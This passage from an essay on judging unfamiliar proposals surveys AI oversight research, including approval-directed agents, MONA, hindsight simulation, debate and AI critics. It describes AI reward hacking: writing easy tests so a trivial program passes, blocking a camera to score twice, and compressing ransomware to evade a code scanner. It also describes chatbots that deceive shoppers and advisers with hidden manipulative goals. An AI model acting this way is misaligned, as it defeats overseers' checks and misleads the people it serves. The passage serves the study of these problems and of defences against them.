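A correlation of about 0.45 gives the σ of 2 used for unfamiliar proposals. In Si's study, the correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas was 0.17, which would give a σ of 5.7. With only 24 ideas, however, the correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.54, which would give a σ of about 1.6. The later scores were also imperfect measures of the ideas' true value, so the experts' real errors may have been smaller than these figures.

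People would also need to try some low-rated proposals to find out which ones they were wrong to reject. Random assignment made Si's data useful for this, but nobody could build randomly chosen settlements on the same scale.

Another approach is to have evaluators rate the same proposal twice, as 63 researchers did in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) without being warned that the idea would be repeated. Differences between a person's two ratings reveal inconsistency, but someone who makes the same mistake both times will look perfectly consistent, so this approach gives only a minimum for evaluators' errors. Disagreement between evaluators has the same limitation, because they may all share a mistake.

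Outcomes also vary between runs of the same plan. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each to measure this variation, and used the result to estimate how accurate the best possible predictions could be. The strongest human participants in their main test also checked how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. An evaluator shouldn't be blamed for variation nobody could have predicted, but people in a town with only one settlement can't tell how much of its success was luck.

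The settlement has no past ratings or results. Planners could estimate the errors for moderately unfamiliar housing schemes, such as cohousing, and assume that the errors for the settlement are at least as large, which would give them a minimum discount. To estimate the full discount, they would have to assume that the trend continues beyond any scheme people have tried, which they couldn't yet test.

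## Judging before the outcome or after a simulated one

A discount corrects for evaluators' errors after they have rated a proposal. Developers can also try to prevent some of those errors by changing what evaluators know when they rate it. Two methods from 2025 take opposite approaches. In one, people judge each action only by what they expect it to lead to, while in the other they first see a simulated outcome. Both methods then use the judgements to train an AI system, so the choice between them affects which proposals the system learns to make as well as how accurately people rate them.

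### Doing what an overseer would approve of

Both methods build on the approval-directed agent in Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital. This agent, which Christiano calls Arthur, takes whatever action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate highest. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move it thinks most likely to win, even if Hugh would think it a blunder, while Arthur plays the move it expects Hugh to rate highest.

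An action has to look good to both, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two would allow. Christiano suggests raising this limit by strengthening the overseer. Arthur only has to predict the rating, so the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than a real person could. Hugh can also rate the small choices a chess program makes while searching for a move, instead of the move itself.

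In return, Christiano expects mistakes in the design to do less damage. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from people who might correct it. But if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would probably do careless work, and people would soon notice.

The timing of the overseer's judgment also matters. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains this with a distinction from Abram Demski. A system that seeks the highest possible rating may deceive or brainwash the person who will give it. But if the person judges the plan before it is carried out, as they are now, a plan to brainwash them scores badly because they object to it. Byrnes compares this to a man who would love the approval of an honest friend he admires, but doesn't seek it by deceit because he can imagine what the friend would think of that plan.

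Byrnes also warns that a system inventing new nanotechnology may form plans using concepts its overseer has never encountered, in which case the overseer has no way to judge those plans. People also could not inspect the billions of plans such a system might consider. Developers would need a trained substitute for the overseer, and its judgements might differ from the real person's.

### Training on foresight alone

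In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval-direction into a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, a system gets a high reward through several actions that only work together, such as disabling a check and then doing what the check would have caught.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in situation s learns to choose the action a with the highest value of:

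r(s, a) + expected later rewards

The second term leads the system to set up future rewards, including ones its designers didn't intend. MONA removes that term and replaces it with a person's judgement:

r(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the action, and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful.

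Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent read a programming task and wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. A language model rewarded it for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task. The agent then wrote a program and earned a second reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed.

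This arrangement makes cheating easy. If the task is to check whether a number is prime, for example, the agent can write ten correct tests that all use prime numbers. A program that always answers "yes" passes them all. Suppose either set of tests earns 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests or 1.0 on easy ones. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests with the total, 1.5 or 1.9, so it favours the easy tests. MONA rewards that choice with only the 0.9 for the tests themselves, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer easy ones.

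Agents with ordinary training learned to write easy tests and earned high rewards, but did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Agents trained with MONA earned lower rewards but did better on the held-back tests, even though both groups received the same feedback and discovered while exploring that they could write easy tests. These results held over ten runs of each method, although the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such tasks to have room to improve.

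MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post, also called *MONA*, that some agents wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test. An agent also still has a reason to make each action look as good as possible to the overseer.

### Six ways to construct approval

The overseer can put a great deal of work into r^A. A research team could spend thousands of hours on the likely effects of one action. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the agent took it. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

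1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them do it.
2. The overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the AI system carries on, without seeing what the system does next.
3. The overseer leaves the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a realistic simulation or in the real world, and bases approval on the result.
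5. The AI system finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer judges the consequences.
6. The AI system finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer judges the final result. This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

They used the second way in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The first is more restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have carried out. The third creates a new problem because traders in a prediction market might correctly forecast that a plan will get a high reward without mentioning that it will do so by cheating.

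For the settlement with no permanent households, a council using the first way would approve regular regrouping only if its own planners could see how to make it work. A council using the fifth would watch ten years of simulated life there and rate what it saw. In the experiments, reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes.

### The cost of rejecting what nobody understands

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized its brilliance only after the game. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, says the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. An overseer judging the move before seeing its outcome would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA.

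AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. Most tasks have no such measure. A baffling plan that scores well on an imperfect measure may be a real discovery or may exploit a fault in the measure, and people may not be able to tell which. A system trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies that people can't see the point of, whether the strategies are good or bad.

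The system can still do things its overseer could not. It might work much faster than people, or find a new strategy and explain why it should succeed. Since experts later came to understand Move 37, a good enough explanation might have won their approval in advance. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its actions makes one-step tricks more likely, because the agent can earn approval by being persuasive.

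Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose a share g of the baffling, high-scoring strategies are good and bring a benefit G, while the rest do harm L. Giving them all up is worthwhile if:

(1 − g) × L > g × G

If nine in ten proposals are good, rejecting them all is better only if the harm from a bad one is more than nine times the benefit from a good one. A bad move in Go can lose only one game, so a Go program should keep its strange moves. The benefit can also go beyond the game. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says that Go players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says Move 37 signalled that AI was ready for real scientific problems. For the settlement, the harm from a bad proposal, L, includes harm to children who had no say. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend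 MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

### Showing evaluators what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, are concerned that if people rate a conversation with a chatbot as soon as it ends, the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too hopeful about the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, predicts what the person would do next and what would result, and shows the evaluator that outcome before they give a rating.

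They define two ways to value a conversation:

- **Foresight value:** the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the person's beliefs
- **Hindsight value:** the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

Here, s is the state of the world when the conversation ends, and z is the person's state of mind, which affects what they do next. EU is the total benefit the person can expect from then on, with later benefits counting for less. The formulas differ only in whose beliefs about the world they use. A chatbot can change the person's beliefs by what it tells them, but it can't change the simulator's if developers don't let the simulator use the conversation to predict the outcome.

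Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a particular model is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and the real chance that it has 8K is 10%. A chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, and the shopper buys it. The foresight value, which uses the shopper's belief, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value, which uses the real chance, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. With an honest chatbot, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the false claim over honesty, and training on hindsight does the reverse.

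Liang and colleagues first tried this with a language model playing the shoppers and simulating the outcomes. They scored real benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with the cheapest one scoring 1. They converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training of one chatbot | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
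|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, larger simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, smaller simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The smaller simulator predicted outcomes less accurately, but the chatbot trained with it still did much better than the one trained on immediate ratings.

They then recruited 200 people to test two chatbots, one trained each way. Each person saw a list of products with some features hidden, and received a requirement such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price. They then decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

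| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight away | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were so close that chance could easily explain the difference, and people using the worse one were less satisfied only after they learned what they had bought. People who gave the chatbot trained on hindsight higher first ratings also tended to benefit more. Liang and colleagues found no significant such relationship for the other chatbot, so its first ratings were a poor guide to whether it had helped.

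### False hopes or corrupted evaluations

Each method removes an incentive that the other leaves in place.

| What the AI system does | Approval from foresight | Approval after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false promise | Rewarded if the evaluator believes it | Penalised if the simulation shows that it was false |
| Takes an early step that will distort a later evaluation | Not rewarded unless the step itself looks useful | Rewarded if the outcome then looks good |
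| Finds a good plan that nobody understands | Not rewarded | Rewarded if the simulation shows the benefit |

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the second row with an agent whose task is to make money. It discovers that it can send emails containing ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. Its developers scan outgoing code and penalise the agent for anything malicious. An agent that gets credit for final results could learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. With MONA it has no reason to learn this, even if the overseer has never thought of the trick, because compressing the code doesn't look useful to the overseer.

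If an AI system running the settlement earned approval from residents surveyed after five simulated years, it might learn to move those with complaints out before the survey. A planner judging the plan in advance wouldn't approve those moves without some other reason. But the same planner might approve the whole settlement because of a misleading description that a simulation could expose.

Liang and colleagues' criticism applies to MONA as well as ordinary ratings. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent gains nothing by influencing later situations or rewards, but they acknowledge that it can still gain by influencing the approval it is about to receive. Replying directly to the hindsight method, they argue that telling people what they want to hear is a one-step trick. They would keep foresight approval and look for other ways to catch such tricks, such as having AI systems debate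 each action in front of the overseer.

This reply depends on one-step tricks being easier to catch. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine an evaluation, and that designers can make each step small enough to limit the harm. These are good reasons to prefer small steps, but the shopping study suggests that people can miss a trick even in a very short conversation. A copy of the product list would have exposed the false claims, though, so better checking might have protected the shoppers without a simulated outcome.

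Liang and colleagues also argue that a simulator doesn't need to be accurate, because the AI system has no incentive to distort it. But a system can still benefit from errors it didn't cause. If a simulator underestimates how much noise bothers people, a system that tries thousands of housing designs may learn to propose noisy ones, because the simulator would rate them too highly. The smaller simulator did nearly as well as the larger one in the shopping experiment, but a wider range of possible proposals would give a system more errors to find.

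Developers may be able to combine the two methods by training a system on foresight approval and using simulated outcomes only to check how often the evaluators were wrong. The system would then get no direct reward for misleading the check. But if developers repeatedly discarded systems that failed the check and released one that passed, they would gradually select for systems that do well in the simulation, including by exploiting its errors.

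A little hindsight may also be fairly safe. One of the blog post's authors recommends in the comments letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. An overseer who sees that a click has opened the wrong page can avoid rewarding a simple error, and the agent has little opportunity to plan around such a short look ahead.

### What a simulation can show about a new way of life

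Neither group tested its method on an outcome that was new to everyone. The shoppers knew what they needed, and the product list recorded whether each television had it. In the study with real people, the hindsight came from that list, not from a simulation. Once buyers knew the facts, they had little difficulty judging whether they had chosen well.

A simulation could still correct some predictions about the settlement. If the proposal promises that residents can leave with a month's notice, a simulation of the rules could show residents failing to get their money out in time. It could also show how many times a child would change households by age ten. An AI system trained this way would have less reason to make false promises on such points, even though nobody has lived in the settlement.

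It is much less clear what a simulation could show about how those changes feel. A simulator built from past data would have to extrapolate from data on boarding schools, foster care and communes. Even if it generated a convincing diary for a simulated resident, evaluators would only have another description to read.

The missing part may also distort comparisons between designs. Suppose one settlement regroups its residents every three months and another does so once a year. A simulator scores the first at 6 and the second at 5 for rent, meals and housework, but leaves out regrouping because it has no data on it. If regrouping subtracts 5 from the first design and 1 from the second, their true values are 1 and 4. An evaluator who relies on the simulation will choose the first design, which is worse, and an AI system trained on these evaluations will learn to propose more designs like it.

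Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings get closer to ideal ones as evaluators see further ahead. If people give each month 99% as much weight as the month before, the months after the first five years carry 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, of the total weight. Even a perfect five-year simulation could therefore miss more than half of what matters. The researchers concede that one simple query to a simulator may not be enough for a long process with many stages.

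Their definition of hindsight value also assumes that preferences stay the same, which is reasonable for someone buying a television. Evaluators who watch a simulation of the settlement still have the preferences of people who live in private households. They may be horrified to see residents who no longer miss privacy, or they may take the residents' contentment at face value. Either way, they have learned what a simulator predicts residents will report, but like Mary in her black-and-white room, they haven't had the experience themselves. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence than the judgment of people who have lived with the outcome.

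### What foresight leaves out

Foresight approval doesn't need a simulator, but it limits an AI system to proposals whose value evaluators can already appreciate. If the planners can't see why anyone would want to change households four times a year, the system will learn not to propose it. As with any rejected proposal, nobody finds out whether this protected people from a bad settlement or deprived them of a good one.

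MONA also offers little protection when someone has to approve an entire settlement at once, because the plan is then one very large step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that people find large steps hard to evaluate too. Designers could divide the plan into smaller steps, starting with shared meals for a few families, and real trials could follow the same order. Each step would then be closer to something people have experienced. But a series of steps that each look sensible can still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved at the start, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't guarantee this won't happen.

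Poor foresight can also encourage cheating, which the researchers studied in a simple game called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, but the agent can block the camera with another block and then score twice. When approval was based on perfect foresight, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed, which made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, they could still find a planning distance that let the agent succeed without cheating. Finding that distance requires a way to recognise cheating, which would be harder to provide for the settlement than for the game.

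Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One model estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of cheating, and the difference between the two served as the approval. The table compares the best run with results from the original researchers' data.

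| Training | Did the task as intended | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating may not show that the approval was safe. Training also lasted no more than about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or started to cheat.

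Heath's models had examples of both good behaviour and cheating to learn from, but nobody has such examples for life in the settlement. A substitute for the overseer would therefore have to learn from judgements of more familiar places. One that gave low approval to everything it didn't recognise would lead the system to keep proposing ordinary flats. If it mistakenly gave high approval to some unfamiliar designs, the system would learn to propose those, and the council couldn't discover the error by foresight alone.

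## AI assistance for evaluators of unfamiliar options

A council that can't judge the settlement plan by foresight alone could ask other AI systems for help. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves at a task. Most of these methods turn a question that is too hard for the evaluator into questions the evaluator can answer. This should work well for the settlement's budget, but it may not work for deciding whether life without a permanent household would be good.

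### Breaking the question into parts

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to AI assistants, which can split them further. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, another of Christiano's Arbital essays, describes one version. An AI system proposes actions and usually carries them out. About 1% of the time, a second system can challenge the proposal first. If it does, a human operator consults as many assistants as she needs, each of which works on the same principle, and then scores both the proposal and the challenge. This teaches the first system to make proposals that survive review and the second to object only when it has a good case.

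Suppose the council wants to know whether the settlement would be good for children. Assistants might divide the question like this:

1. How often would a child change households? (At four times a year, 40 times by the age of ten.)
2. Which adults would move with the child?
3. How have children in foster care fared after repeated moves?
4. What would it be like to grow up this way when every other child nearby does too?

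A planner can check the first two answers against the plan. For the third, an assistant can collect studies and explain how foster children differ from the settlement's children. Nobody has direct evidence on the fourth, and dividing it into questions about bedtimes, meals and goodbyes produces smaller questions that also lack direct evidence. Amplification can therefore improve the council's predictions and its valuation of any feature that people have already lived with, but the council still has to estimate the part without direct evidence and decide how much it matters.

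Christiano's hopes for the method depend on AI systems explaining their choices nearly as well as they make them, and on people with assistants telling good explanations from bad ones. He points out that this is easy when the operator can let the system do the task and look at the result, but hard when the task takes a very long time, as ten years of communal life would.

Writing sub-questions that help people find answers is difficult, even when the answers exist. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 UK freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to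 help them check its answer.

People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to help a non-expert's research. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably write better questions. But the main questions people were trying to answer had known answers they could look up, which makes those questions much easier to break into useful smaller ones than the council's.

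### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Its supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would let a judge recognise a correct answer without being able to find it. In a debate about the settlement, each side would have a reason to mention whatever the other left out. One might point out that residents could lie to the AI system about whom they get along with. Debate is therefore a promising way to find possibilities missing from the council's list, although both debaters could overlook the same one.

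*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, true or false, and the judge could question the adviser.

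| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The individual judges who read a debate improved significantly, but they started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement may just reflect an unusually bad start. Their final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing either, because there were only about 90 of them. The voting results are stronger. Confidence was also informative, since judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. Discussing the debate in a group didn't improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), so a council might do as well by hearing the arguments and voting separately.

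Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger AI system. For a given gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but it became less likely to succeed in all four contests as the stronger system improved.

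Carro and colleagues note that debate did better than consultancy in earlier experiments where the debaters could use a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting judges answer on their own. Debaters arguing about the settlement's food bill could know far more than the council does. But neither debater has experienced regular regrouping, so the council would have to choose between two guesses about what it feels like, and might choose the more eloquent one.

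### Critiques and warnings

A simpler method is to have one AI system look for faults in a proposal and show them to the evaluator. It might find that the settlement's budget is based on nobody leaving in the first year, or that the plan relies on a misreading of a foster care study. These criticisms mostly improve the council's predictions, and the council still has to decide which faults are serious enough to reject the plan.

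Many people already find such critiques useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, an AI research conference, where AI systems reviewed papers alongside human reviewers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Their preference doesn't establish that the AI reviews led to better decisions about which papers to accept.

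If evaluators all rely on the same critique, their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. In a test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper using the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish much. A council could avoid the problem by having members record their own objections before they read the AI's.

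A critic can also watch how an AI system tries to persuade people. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, with an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate, succeeded 65.4% of the time. The success rate fell to 30.4% when a second AI system, a weaker model than the adviser, read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation.

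The warnings also made people less willing to follow honest advice, which lowered honest advisers' success by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the second system sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. The researchers could count these mistakes because they had decided in advance which choices were better. A similar system could warn the council that a presentation exaggerated the benefits of communal meals, but the plan might still be good.

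### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers saw GPT-4's answers before they started their research. After the research, they were more confident in those answers on average, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a group who could earn $15 for each question they got right. The researchers attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. People may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer, even if its conclusion was wrong.

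Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and were also right 73% of the time on average. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, though two others did worse than almost everyone. Someone who accepted GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%, slightly better than the average for any of the groups.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed similar questions with a chatbot. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI's answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group wasn't reliably more accurate overall, but it did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

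In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested which kinds of explanation mislead people. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and an AI model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Some saw only the answers, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. In the table, the figures for wrong answers are derived from the other two columns.

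| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the working | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw an argument that the answer was right. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer were the only ones that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six points could be chance.

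In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer was right switched to a wrong AI suggestion about a third of the time.

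Explanations don't always increase mistaken trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received either no explanation or one of two kinds of explanation, with no detectable difference in how often they relied on wrong advice. People still said the explanations were helpful, so an evaluator's feeling that an explanation helped is weak evidence that it did.

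The council would be especially exposed to this problem because it would start from a proposal an AI system had already recommended. It could ask for the cases for and against the settlement together, and have some members study the housing problem before seeing the plan. The researchers could find mistakes by looking up the right answers, but the council might have to wait ten years to discover its own.

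### Leaving the forecast to AI

The council could also hand the prediction to a specialist, and AI systems are now very good at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so it matters which bots the council consults.

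In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he thought they couldn't compete. He also reports a July 2026 announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions.

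These contests use questions with checkable answers, such as "Will at least 200 of the first 300 residents still live in the settlement after three years?" An AI forecast of that could be very useful. "Will those years have been good for them?" has no checkable answer unless someone first decides what would count as a yes. The council might decide that it means at least 70% of residents rating their lives 7 out of 10 or higher in a survey. Forecasters could then predict the survey result, but people would already have made a value judgment by choosing that measure.

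It would also be hard to measure how accurate AI systems are at forecasts like this. Forecasters usually predict what would happen if the council approved a plan, so nobody can score their forecasts for the plans it rejects. The few plans that go ahead may take years to show results. Until then, the council would have to rely on a forecaster's record on more ordinary questions, and a forecaster who is accurate on those may not be accurate about households that a machine regroups.

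### Can the question be divided at all?

The difficulty with the settlement may apply to all of these methods. The argument runs:

1. Scalable oversight helps by turning a hard question into questions that people can answer reliably.
2. Whether a new way of life would be good depends partly on what it is like to live it.
3. If nobody has lived that way, nobody can reliably answer that part, and dividing it doesn't help.
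4. Therefore these methods can't make approval of such a way of life reliable.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about getting AI systems to report honestly what they know. It mostly concerns questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, such as whether someone has stolen a diamond. The report places the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" far outside that scope, because answering it might require concepts that people don't yet have.

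The third premise is too strong, because the council can ask a factual question instead, such as whether residents who were free to leave would say after five years that they were glad they came. Pettigrew's method also treats people's future reactions as facts, and an AI system might predict them correctly. But the council couldn't check the prediction before approving the plan, and there is no similar settlement where the system could have shown that it predicts such reactions well. Even a correct prediction would leave open whether the residents' later preferences should decide the matter.

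A defender of these methods could also say that the council doesn't need to answer every part. How far this helps depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from the part that nobody can answer. Suppose the value of the settlement is the sum of four parts: money, housework, safety, and how it feels to be regrouped. The council's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 for each of the first three and 4 for the last. If the parts are independent, its uncertainty about the total is:

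√(2² + 2² + 2² + 4²) = √28, or about 5.3

AI assistance that removed all doubt about the first three parts would reduce the total uncertainty only to 4. If the uncertainty about regrouping were 1, the same assistance would reduce the total from about 3.6 to 1. So assistance could resolve most of what matters about a radio-frequency chip and still leave the council unsure about the settlement. Adding up the parts also assumes that they don't affect one another. If regrouping makes shared meals awkward, the council could judge each part correctly and still misjudge the settlement as a whole.

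More checks don't necessarily help either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses cases in which a person checks an AI's claims over several rounds. It considers how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 10% and 20%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time, and four independent checks at most 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But extra checks help much less when they share a weakness, as with safety arguments that rest on the same assumption. Someone who has never lived in anything like the settlement may, for that reason, misjudge every check on how living there feels.

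The argument therefore shows only that AI assistance can't replace missing experience when the decision depends on it. Assistance could still help people evaluate unfamiliar ways of life. For example, a good critic or debater could keep the council from approving a bad plan by pointing out a single serious fault that people already understand, which may be enough to reject it.

### Understanding before approving

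Some researchers want to require evaluators to understand a proposal before approving it. In the short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman (2023) suggested that AI systems should ask a person for approval before doing anything consequential, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay". The AI might therefore first have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

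Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. He said companies would be under pressure to drop the requirement because it slows them down, but he was more worried that regulators would use it to stop AI systems from doing jobs they should be allowed to do. He compared this to New York's subway trains, which he said still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them.

The council has a further problem because the AI system submitting the proposal for approval would write both the lesson and the quiz. Members could answer every question correctly and still know nothing about a weakness that the lesson left out. A separate system or an independent expert could write the questions instead.

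*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes independent audits for companies where AI systems do much of the research and write most of the code. Auditors would choose an important piece of work and question the people responsible for it, without AI assistance, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. If the team didn't understand the work well enough, development would stop until it did. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release its products.

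The team would need to understand thoroughly how the work was designed and what it does, and to know its main findings well. Bodkin and colleagues would not expect people to explain how an AI model works internally any better than the rest of the field can. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully, so the prospect of an audit alone might improve understanding. They don't yet have results from real audits.

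Bodkin and colleagues say that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. This seems too strong, because mathematicians accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 after computers had checked it, although nobody had read all of it. Requiring understanding makes more sense for something like the settlement, where no such check exists and the evaluator's judgement is the main safeguard.

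An audit of the council could test whether members knew how the system chose new groups, what happened to residents' money when they left, and how the evidence from foster care differed from the plan. It could also test whether they knew that nobody had evidence about growing up there. The audit would be worth doing because people who know what is missing may approve less readily, but it couldn't give members the missing experience.

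### Deferring to people who will know more

If today's evaluators can't judge an outcome, they could try to leave the judgement to people who will have had time to learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* sketches a way for an AI system to act on such people's views in advance:

1. A person considers the different versions of themselves that might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today. With honest answers from the AI about what would happen to each one, they choose the version they would most trust to decide. They might prefer one who has eaten and slept, for example.
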